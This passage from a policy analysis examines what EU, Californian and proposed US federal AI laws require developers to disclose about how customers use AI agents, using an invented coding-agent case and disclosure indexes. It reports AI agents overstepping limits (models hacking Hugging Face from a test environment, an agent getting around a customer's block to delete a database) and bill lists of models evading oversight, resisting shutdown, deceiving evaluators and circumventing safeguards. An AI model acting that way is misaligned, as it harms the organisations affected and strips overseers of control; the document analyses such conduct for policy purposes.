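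In its draft guidelines, the Commission says the existing categories can accommodate agents if regulators look at what linked agents do together and read providers' claims as a whole. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach and notes that national authorities are expected to follow it.

Much of the Act suits agents that qualify as high-risk, though which agents qualify is a harder question. Human oversight of high-risk systems must be proportionate to their autonomy, people must be able to stop them safely, and monitoring can extend to their interactions with other AI systems.

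A test based on purpose doesn't account for the features that make one agent riskier than another. A tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application, while a coding agent that can delete a company's records without anyone's approval is not. Under the Commission's rule on human involvement, providers can't escape their duties by adding an approval button, but removing every approval from an ordinary agent doesn't make it high-risk either.

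This result has a reasonable defence. The Act concentrates on harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A rejected applicant never agreed to the use of an agent and may not know about it, while a business that gives a coding agent access to its own database has chosen the risk and can negotiate over who pays for any damage. The Commission also says that a short, exhaustive list spares most systems unnecessary burdens.

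This defence is weaker when an agent harms outsiders, for example by breaking into another company's network. The rules for general-purpose models are meant to address that danger, but they apply to the model's provider. A small company that builds a coding agent on another company's model is not a model provider, and its agent is not high-risk, so it has no monitoring duty under either set of rules, even if it holds the only approval records.

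Another difficulty is that the Act assumes a provider settles a system's purpose before release, whereas a general agent gets a new task with every instruction. If a manager asks an office agent to pick the best five of 200 applicants, that single request may change the agent's intended purpose. If it does, the manager's employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs a monitoring plan. If it doesn't, and the agent's original provider had excluded hiring, the agent has done a high-risk job that no one has a duty to monitor. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

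The Commission can also add uses to Annex III without a new law, after considering criteria that include how autonomously a system acts and how widely people use it. But it can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as systems already on the list. General coding agents would probably need a new area, which legislators would have to approve. The Commission must report on the need for new areas by 2 August 2028.

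To judge how widely people use agents, the Commission would need the kind of data that Article 72 leaves with companies. The Act requires member states and national authorities to give the Commission information it requests for its reviews, but that clause does not mention companies.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

#### When monitoring starts

Sources disagree about whether the monitoring duties are in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, an entry in a tracker of technology rules, lists post-market monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026. Addleshaw Goddard writes that the core duties for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028.

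The Act's text gives the tracker some support. The Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and the EU's amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. The original Act had also delayed the rule on regulated products and "the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", but the amendment removed the quoted phrase.

Three other parts of the text point the other way, and together they are decisive:

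- Articles 72 and 73 bind providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which determines what is high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections.
- Article 72 requires providers to check compliance with requirements that are also postponed.
- Article 111's exemption for older systems whose design has not changed significantly now covers most of those released before the new dates.

The articles are therefore in force but do not yet bind anyone. An agent sold for a use in Annex III will come under them from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and one that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product from 2 August 2028. The Commission took the same view in draft guidelines it wrote before legislators adopted the amendment, describing the "corresponding obligations" as postponed too.

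The amendment took machinery, such as a factory robot with an AI safety component, out of the Act's direct monitoring rules. It requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

According to the amendment, the exemption for older systems covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. A company that sold its first copy of a screening agent in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that version for years without monitoring it. But agents change quickly, and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change of design, which would end the exemption. It is less clear whether connecting a new tool would count.

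#### The monitoring template

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of the elements they must include, by 2 February 2026. The amendment replaced this with the guidance due in September 2027, which will include a voluntary template. Legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations.

The change makes it less likely that anyone will be able to compare agents. A binding list could have required every provider to record the same data, such as the number of sessions and the share of decisions a person reviewed. Providers can now choose their own measures, so two companies with identical products may define a reviewed decision differently. The voluntary template could still become a common standard if regulators treat it as the normal way to comply, but providers will have only three months to study it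 before the first duties begin.

The Commission may reduce some duties for high-risk products where existing product laws protect people equally well. It may do this for the logging rules in Articles 12 and 19, but not for Articles 72 and 73.

#### The AI Office's role

The AI Office now supervises most systems built on their provider's own model, so an AI company that sells such a screening agent will report serious incidents to that office. The office must then pass the relevant information to a national authority. National authorities remain responsible for agents built on other companies' models and for certain sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise deployers, unless the deployer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

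This could help with usage data, because one office will be able to compare what a company reports about its model with what it records about its agent. If a company refuses a formal decision requiring information, the AI Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on violations, so enforcement cases could reveal some facts about use, subject to confidentiality.

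### The invented case under Article 72

Suppose the company releases a new version of its coding agent in Europe in 2028, so the exemption for older systems doesn't apply. If the company sells the agent only for software work and clearly excludes the uses in Annex III, Article 72 does not cover the agent and so does not require the company to analyse the two million sessions or the 12% that ran without step-by-step approval. The company also does not have to report the deleted database under Article 73.

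Now suppose the company advertises the agent for "any job you do on a computer" and excludes nothing. On the Commission's reading, the agent is high-risk, so the company must have a monitoring plan. It could hardly evaluate the agent without counting sessions. It might argue that the plan only has to cover hiring, lending and other listed uses, but Article 72 refers to the performance of the system. The AI Office could then ask for the two million and 12% figures. If the deletion counted as serious harm to property, which is as doubtful here as it is for general-purpose models, the company would have to report it to the AI Office within 15 days. The public would still not see the plan, the figures or any report.

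In a third version, the company excludes hiring, but a recruitment firm ignores the exclusion and runs 6,000 of the two million sessions to rank candidates. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must monitor those 6,000 sessions, supervised by a national authority. The company holds many of the logs but has no duty to help, because it had ruled out that use. The authority could learn how the agent performed in those sessions, which are 0.3% of the total, but they would not include the one with the deleted database.

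## What have these laws revealed about use so far?

The laws have revealed very little to the public. Only two have applied long enough to leave any record: California's SB 53, since January 2026, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, since August 2025. Most of what outsiders know about how people use agents comes from research that developers chose to publish. OpenAI itself disclosed the best-known agent failure of 2026, in which its models hacked the platform Hugging Face.

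### A release document under SB 53

SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report inside a larger document, such as a system card. Companies were publishing these cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, before any law required them. Combining the two saves work but makes it hard to tell which parts the law required. Any figures on how customers use the model are voluntary.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI launched in February 2026, was one of the first major releases under SB 53. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having high capability in cybersecurity, according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Model Republic article by the Midas Project, which tracks violations of AI companies' safety policies. The group argues that under OpenAI's own framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment,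 in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The group could make that argument because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report on the model.

Outsiders can therefore use release documents to check some of a company's promises, though not to learn how customers later use the model.

### Scores for disclosure about use

Two research teams have measured how much companies disclose, both before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score was 40.7, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The researchers rewrote the indicators and added new companies in 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable. Some of the fall is real, though, because some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed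 before.

Twelve of the 100 indicators concern usage data and impact. To earn all twelve points, a company would have to disclose, among other things:

- how much people use the model through its various distribution channels
- a representative, anonymised data set that sorts queries into categories of use
- statistics on use in different parts of the world
- the number of monthly active users of each of its five main products that use the model
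- the split between consumer and business use
- its five largest government contracts for the model

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require companies to publish any of these. The twelve indicators also omit how long agents run and how often people approve their actions, so a company could earn every point without disclosing the figures that matter most for judging agents.

Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about usage, impact, training data and training compute. They do not expect market forces to change this. IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one.

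Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Most of the difference came from indicators on what happens after release, such as information about usage policies. This is weak evidence that the Code worked. The researchers had finished scoring by October 2025, about two months after the EU's rules began to apply, and companies that sign a transparency code may already be more open than others. The group of signatories is also small, so IBM's score of 95 raises its average. Usage policies, which set out what customers may do, are also much easier to publish than data on what customers did.

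The scores partly measure how much effort companies put into reporting. Wan and colleagues asked each company for a report on its practices, and the companies that prepared one scored considerably higher. The team had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

### What is public about agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents rather than companies. The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields of information about each agent from public sources and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

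The team found no public information for 135 (56%) of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact. Agents for business workflows had the largest gaps, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants that can use tools. Only four agents had system cards about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. SB 53 doesn't require such cards because its transparency report covers a model, not the product built around it.

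The index does contain useful deployment data on human control. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that work autonomously do not. Six of the business agents can start work in response to an event such as a new email and finish it without human involvement.

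These facts describe what each product allows. They do not include how many customers accept the default settings or how many turn approvals off.

The index also helps explain why the state laws would miss many agents even if their reporting requirements were better. Almost all of the 30 agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. HubSpot, a business software company, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models. Breeze asks for approval of actions by default, but customers can set up agents that start automatically and run without approval. HubSpot is not a frontier developer under SB 53 unless it has also trained a frontier model. OpenAI is a frontier developer, but the approval settings are in HubSpot's product, and HubSpot does not have to report on them to California.

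Staufer and colleagues collected their data up to 31 December 2025, so the index is most useful as a baseline for SB 53. Repeating it would show whether companies disclosed more during the law's first year. The researchers conclude that voluntary reporting has been insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed.

### What a developer can measure

In February 2026, Anthropic published the kind of data that these laws leave out. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on an analysis of millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company's researchers could follow a session from start to finish. In its public API, through which other businesses send requests to its models, they could study only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message.

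| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time Claude works before it stops (median) | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Time at the extreme (99.9th percentile) | Claude Code | Under 25 minutes in late September 2025, over 45 minutes in early January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user lets every action run without approval | Claude Code | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
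| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Tool calls that appear to have a human involved | API | 73% overall: 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Tool calls that appear irreversible | API | 0.8% |
| Tool calls for software engineering | API | Nearly 50% |

The hypothetical company would need only the third measure to calculate its 12%. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, so a description of its settings would suggest close supervision. But usage data show that experienced users turn off these approval requests in more than two out of five sessions.

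The longest runs grew steadily across model releases, without a jump when a new model appeared. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users may also have learned to trust the agent and given it more ambitious work. The trend reversed somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled within weeks and people came back from holiday to different kinds of work. A report published only at release would have missed both the growth and the reversal.

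The study also shows why a regulator would need more than one number. With experience, the share of sessions with full automatic approval roughly doubled, but users also interrupted the agent almost twice as often. The first figure alone would suggest a loss of oversight. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although interruptions are an imperfect sign of supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

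Anthropic's figures have other weaknesses, most of which the company lists itself:

- Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented staff from manually checking the underlying records.
- The API data cannot show whether a person reviewed the work later in a customer's own software.
- Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests.
- Agents that take many small steps, such as coding agents, count for more in the API sample than agents that do a job in a few steps.

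Readers also cannot turn the percentages into totals. The API sample contained 998,481 tool calls, so 0.8% is about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. To estimate how many happen each day, a reader would need Anthropic's total number of tool calls.

The study also includes some data on internal use. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures are similar to the information about internal supervision that Charnock and colleagues want developers to report.

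No law required Anthropic to publish any of this, and no law requires it to do so again. A later Anthropic study used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, mainly to examine whether people without formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex technical work. That is useful to know, but the two studies address different questions, so they don't track the same thing over time, and the next set of public figures depends on the company's interests.

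Other developers have also become more open about use. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes AI companies, reviewed 13 organisations' practices using more than 150 public documents for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). The report rates the leading companies' progress on sharing usage information as "significant", the highest mark it gives them on any of four practices. Its summary rates the other companies' progress as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. The coalition also concludes that companies hosting their own models can track how and why people use those models without compromising privacy. This weakens the argument that customers' privacy rules out usage reporting altogether, at least for aggregated figures from hosted models.

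### The Hugging Face hack

The hack was the first prominent test of SB 53's incident reporting. State officials said the hack did not meet the law's threshold, Pho reported. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had just caused the incident and had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The state then used other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November, Bonta sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Prosecutors might have wanted a subpoena even if OpenAI had filed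 a full incident report, but the state had to investigate to get details that a broader reporting duty could have supplied within 15 days. The lawsuit could eventually put some of those details in public court records.

The hack began in a test environment, so it reveals more about a developer's control of its own models than about customers' use.

Reporting of the same event also differed between laws. California did not require a report, but according to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that governments still disagree on key definitions and scope.

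The EU's wider definition has not produced a clear record either. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, discusses two other incidents from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public collection of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. It favors reading the duty more broadly, in line with its purpose, and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

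### Reviews of SB 53's first year

The most detailed reviews treat SB 53 as a sound beginning. In the AEI report, John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. This is a good argument for the framework requirement but a weaker one for requiring usage data, because the law can't hold a company to a commitment to publish usage figures if the company never made one.

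Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. By that standard, the law's first year produced little about customers' use, because companies do not have to make claims about it for the government to check.

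The Carnegie report's summary recommends that California get fuller information about incidents, strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It does not mention routine usage data. The report's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, and some also have a stake in it. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

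Before SB 53 took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The first year has largely matched this prediction. A watchdog group raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Attorney General's investigation of OpenAI followed a hack that the company had already made public.

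### What the filings may contain

Regulators may know more than the public. Cal OES could have received detailed usage figures in a summary of internal risks, and the AI Office could have received them in a Model Report's account of how people have used a model. Or a company's filing might contain only one vague sentence. Outsiders cannot tell which, since neither office has to publish these documents.

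The public also can't yet tell how many critical safety incidents developers have reported in California, because the state's first yearly report is not due until 2027.

Outsiders have to rely on what companies volunteer about their internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, includes a company survey with three questions on internal deployment, compared with 16 on whistleblowing policies. None of the survey's four headings covers customers' use.

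Partnership on AI sees this secrecy as part of a wider trend, in which both voluntary commitments and recent legislation are moving disclosure out of public view. It found that the public has more information than ever about AI usage and possible effects on jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Regulators could learn some of this from confidential reports, but the public could not.

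## Would the bills before the US Congress require usage data?

None of the bills would directly require developers to report how customers use AI agents. Two contain wording that would let a federal office create such a requirement. A third would make developers report some kinds of agent misbehaviour even when nobody was harmed. The only bill that would require regular public statistics concerns jobs, and the data would come from employers.

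| Bill | Introduced | Closest it comes to usage data | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108) | 5 November 2025 | Quarterly counts of layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining due to AI | Department of Labor, then the public |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | 26 March 2026 | Rules on a model's "operations" and on the computing power used to run it | Federal Trade Commission and the public |
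| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 25 June 2026 | Reports of models evading oversight or gaining unauthorized access | Department of Commerce, then congressional leaders |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July 2026 | Continuing access to company records for licensed verifiers | Verifiers and Department of Commerce, with redacted reports for the public |
| Coons–Britt–Schatz–Lankford bill | 24 September 2026 | Disclosure requirements for certain AI companies | Federal Trade Commission would enforce them |

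### "Operations" in the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced the most open-ended of these bills, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, a year to write disclosure rules for foundation models. The rules would have to "improve transparency of training data, documentation, testing, data collection during inference, and operations" before a model's commercial release and during its life. Companies would file some of this information with the FTC and publish the rest.

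A company would come under the rules if it provides a foundation model, or services from one, and the model meets any of four tests:

- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, consumers, civil rights or public health
- it has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through other companies
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
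- its training took more than 10^26 operations

These tests could cover a software company that sells an agent built on someone else's model, which the state laws usually do not cover. Such a company would only have to link to the original developer's disclosures and report any significant change it had made itself. The bill would exempt "fully open-source" models but does not define the term.

A company with close to 10 million users would have to count them to know whether the rules applied, but the bill doesn't require it to report the count. The bill also lets the FTC update a threshold for "monthly output instances", although none of the four tests includes such a threshold. The provision is probably left over from an earlier draft that measured how much a model produced.

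#### What the FTC could build on the wording

On data collected during inference, the bill would require only a summary of "whether and how" the company collects and retains it, in the same item as the sources of its training data. "Data collection during inference" might sound like usage data, because inference means running a trained model, but the concern seems to be whether companies keep what people type. Rep. Jacobs's office (2026) describes the item as disclosing "whether user data is collected during use".

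A company could therefore comply by stating that it keeps session logs for 30 days and records whether users approved each command. That statement would contain no statistics, but regulators would learn from it which records exist. The FTC can already order companies to file special reports under the FTC Act, and it would then know which records to request.

The word "operations" gives a stronger basis for requiring usage data. The bill defines inference as the time when a model is "operated by a user to produce a result", so a model's operations plausibly include what users do with it. The drafters also listed operations separately from training, documentation and testing, and applied the rules throughout a model's life. On this reading, the FTC could require yearly figures on agent sessions and on the share that ran without step-by-step approval.

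A company fighting such a rule would point to the bill's official title, which describes information about "the training data and algorithms" in foundation models. It would add that almost everything on the required list describes the model or the company's procedures. The item on adverse incidents, for example, covers how the company monitors and responds to them, but not how many there were. Beyer's explanation in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* also favours the company, since he spoke of gaining insight into how companies train and test models.

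The list is not exhaustive, and the FTC would have to review its rules every year, so it could add usage figures later as agents spread. A rule requiring developers to report only the total number of agent sessions would stand a fair chance in court. A detailed breakdown of customers' tasks would be harder to defend, because it would reveal more about the customers than about how the model operates. The FTC also could not expect a developer to report approvals made inside another company's software.

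#### Computing power as a clue to use

One item on the required list relates to the amount of use. Companies would have to provide information on the computing power used to "train and operate" a model. This could mean the hardware needed to answer a request, which a company knows at release, or the total computing power the model consumed over a period.

Total computing power would be a rough measure of use. Suppose the company with the invented coding agent reported that its model consumed twice as much computing power this quarter as last. Customers might have run four million sessions instead of two million, or the same number of sessions for twice as long. If the model also answers chat questions, the increase might have come entirely from chat. And an agent consumes about the same computing power whether or not someone approves each of its steps, so no one could work out the 12% from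 the total.

#### No exception for trade secrets

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. H.R. 8094 permits redactions only to protect company or model security, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. A company therefore could not remove a session count merely because competitors would find it useful. The exception for complying with federal law would rarely help, because federal law does not prohibit companies from publishing their own trade secrets.

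This would make H.R. 8094 the strongest of the bills for public access if the FTC asked for usage figures. The missing exception might make the agency more cautious about asking. The FTC could instead have companies file sensitive figures privately, which the bill allows, and its founding statute bars it from publishing trade secrets it obtains.

In the invented case, if the rules covered only the required list, the public would learn that the company keeps session logs and perhaps how much computing power it used. The two million sessions and the 12% would become public only if the FTC relied on "operations" to require them. Neither approach would disclose the deleted database, because the company would have to describe only its procedures for incidents.

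### When a new feature counts as a new release

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, follows the same plan as the state laws but would override much state law on the same subjects. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft the two released earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

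The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies companies by both revenue and AI spending. A large frontier developer is one whose group had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company with high AI spending but low revenue would therefore have the heavier duties, unlike in California. Very large frontier developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed verifier.

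The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or one with a "substantial modification". SB 53 lets large developers define a similar phrase themselves. The FRONTIER Act defines its phrase as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of the model's weights. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write more detailed criteria within 180 days of enactment.

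This would close part of the gap that SB 53 leaves for agents. If a company gave its coding agent an overnight mode with open internet access, the company could not avoid a new report by arguing that the model had not changed. The mode makes an unsupervised cyberattack more likely, so it would probably require a risk assessment. Connecting the agent to customers' databases might not require one, because deleting one customer's records falls far short of a catastrophe.

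Changes that customers make on their own would still not require a new report, because the bill keeps the state laws' definition of "deploy". If the share of unattended sessions rose from 12% to 40% while the product's settings stayed the same, the company would not, under that definition, have changed how it deployed the model.

The report would not have to include usage figures either. It would cover the intended uses, the restrictions, the modification, and the risk assessments and their results. Developers could redact trade secrets but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. If a company cited the 12% in a risk assessment and redacted it from the version on its website, the Under Secretary would still receive it.

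### Incidents without injuries

The FRONTIER Act lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws but removes the injury condition from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not someone was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds require no harm and that the Act allows 72 hours for a report, while the earlier draft allowed 15 days.

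Trahan linked the bill to the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in the week she introduced it. In a statement from her office, she argued that it was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". SB 53 did not cover the incident, but the FRONTIER Act probably would. Its exception for evaluations applies only to models that deceive their developers, so losing control of a model during a test would still be covered.

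The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers some failures of customers' agents. If an agent got around a customer's block and deleted a live database, the developer could argue that it never lost control of the model, since it could have shut the agent down at any moment. The Under Secretary could answer that the customer had lost control. If the customer had instead approved a mistaken command, neither side could plausibly call the result a loss of control.

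The form for reporting an incident would include "any additional information" that the Under Secretary requires by regulation. This is a firmer basis for collecting usage figures than California's form provides. The Under Secretary could ask how long the agent had run, whether anyone had approved its plan, and how many similar sessions had ended safely. The data would still cover only sessions connected to an incident, so there would be none for quarters without one.

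#### Summaries of internal use

The FRONTIER Act would also require large frontier developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months, unless the two sides agreed on another schedule. SB 53 requires only a summary of "any" assessment, whereas the FRONTIER Act's wording reads more naturally as requiring an assessment each time.

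The bill would set up a confidential channel for reports on catastrophic risk from a developer's models, "including internal use". Only the internal-use summaries would be compulsory, so a company could choose whether to report that customers were leaving its agents unattended more often.

### Verifiers with access to records

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to reaching usage data in its provisions for outside review. Each large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organization. The Under Secretary would license these organizations after checking their methods and their independence from the AI industry.

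An Illinois auditor can demand less when a company's promises are vague, but a licensed verifier would judge whether the company's framework, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate. If a company promised only "appropriate monitoring" of its agents, the verifier would have more reason to examine that monitoring.

The verifier could request access to unredacted records, personnel, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for its assessments and ongoing monitoring. Its work would cover risks from both third-party use of products and internal use. To judge the danger of unsupervised cyberattacks, it could reasonably ask how many sessions ran without approval and whether the company's monitoring software examined them. The company could impose security rules on this access, but the verifier would have to describe any material limits in its report.

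The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the company at least every six months. If it decided that new information had overturned an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to file an extra report. A sharp rise in unattended sessions could qualify. Under the bill, an outsider with access to the records would make that judgement, whereas the EU's Code of Practice relies on the company to notice such a change and update its own report.

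The bill does not require usage figures in the assessment report, but it gives the Under Secretary several ways to obtain them. The office would set minimum requirements for assessments and could require other materials in each report. It would approve the metrics each verifier proposed in its licence application, which could include the share of unattended sessions. The company and the verifier would also have to show the office the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request, and those materials might include session counts that the verifier had examined.

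Companies would have grounds to object if the Under Secretary required too much usage data. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow", and every assessment under the bill concerns catastrophic risk. A rule requiring figures on unattended agents with network access would fit that purpose, but a rule requiring figures on which industries use agents for bookkeeping would not.

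The public would receive a summary and a redacted copy of each report. Companies could redact trade secrets, but federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary would then decide. SB 53 has no similar procedure. People could not use public-records requests to obtain the assessment reports or supporting materials that the office held.

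If the company in the invented case were large enough to need a verifier, the verifier would probably learn of the two million sessions and the 12%, because it could hardly judge the monitoring of agents without those figures. Commerce officials could then ask for them. The verifier might also learn of the deleted database, although an accidental deletion has little to do with catastrophic risk. If the company's revenue over three years were $4 billion, it would not need a verifier, and the yearly audit might reveal as little as the one in Illinois.

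### Reports of misbehaviour without harm

A narrower bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, could produce more reports about customers' agents than the FRONTIER Act. Moran argued that the country had no formal way to learn when something went wrong as AI systems grew more autonomous, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models are capable enough to need oversight. Their developers would have seven days to report several kinds of event or discovery. Some concern capabilities, such as a model's power to speed up cyberattacks, weapons development or AI research. Others concern behaviour, including attempts to:

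- evade human oversight or resist shutdown
- deceive evaluators or operators
- circumvent safeguards
- obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems or privileges

This behaviour would not have to harm anyone or reach any level of seriousness. The bill leaves out behaviour provoked solely by a test, but only if customers are not using the model and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act the same way when they do.

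An agent that used an administrator's password without permission would therefore trigger a report, though this was uncertain under New York's bill of June 2025. An agent that falsely told a customer it had run tests might also qualify, depending on whether "operators" includes customers. SB 53 covers deception only if the agent deceives the developer.

If the invented agent got around a permission setting in one of every 10,000 sessions, the two million sessions would produce 200 reportable events in a quarter. The Secretary must minimize undue burden and would probably let companies report such events together. A summary of the 200 events would be usage data if it also gave the number of sessions. The bill lets the Secretary ask for "such other information" as is appropriate, which could include that number. Without it, the reports would not show how often such events happen, a weakness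 they would share with every other incident scheme.

Developers would also have to report some near misses in which only luck prevented an incident that would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety. In the hypothetical case, the developer would not have to report an accidental deletion unless the agent had evaded a control or exceeded its permissions.

Commerce would tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most urgent reports within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), and about the others within 30 days. The public could not obtain the reports. Federal agencies could use the information to respond to a danger, but no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer that submitted it or to bring most enforcement actions against that developer.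 This might make companies more candid, but even a clear pattern in one company's reports could not justify stricter rules for that company.

### Quarterly figures on jobs

Of these bills, only the one proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would require quarterly statistics. In a statement from Warner's office (2025), Hawley argued that Americans need an accurate understanding of how AI affects the workforce.

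The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or started retraining because of AI, and how many posts they had decided not to refill. Reports would be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would decide which private companies must also report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish summaries and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end.

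These figures would describe the consequences of AI use, not the use itself. A listed company that bought the invented coding agent and then laid off 40 software testers would report the layoffs if they were "substantially due" to AI, but it would not have to name the agent or state the number of sessions. The agent's developer would report only on its own staff.

The employer would also decide what caused each layoff, so if two companies made identical cuts, one could blame AI and the other weak sales. A developer's session count doesn't depend on that judgement, though it does depend on how the developer defines a session.

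The bill shows that senators from both parties accept frequent reporting on AI and publication by a statistical agency. It lets the Labor Department add the bill's questions to an existing survey, which would lower the cost. The Secretary could add other information about AI's effects on jobs, but that clause is unlikely to cover how closely people supervise agents.

### A Senate disclosure bill and Anthropic's draft

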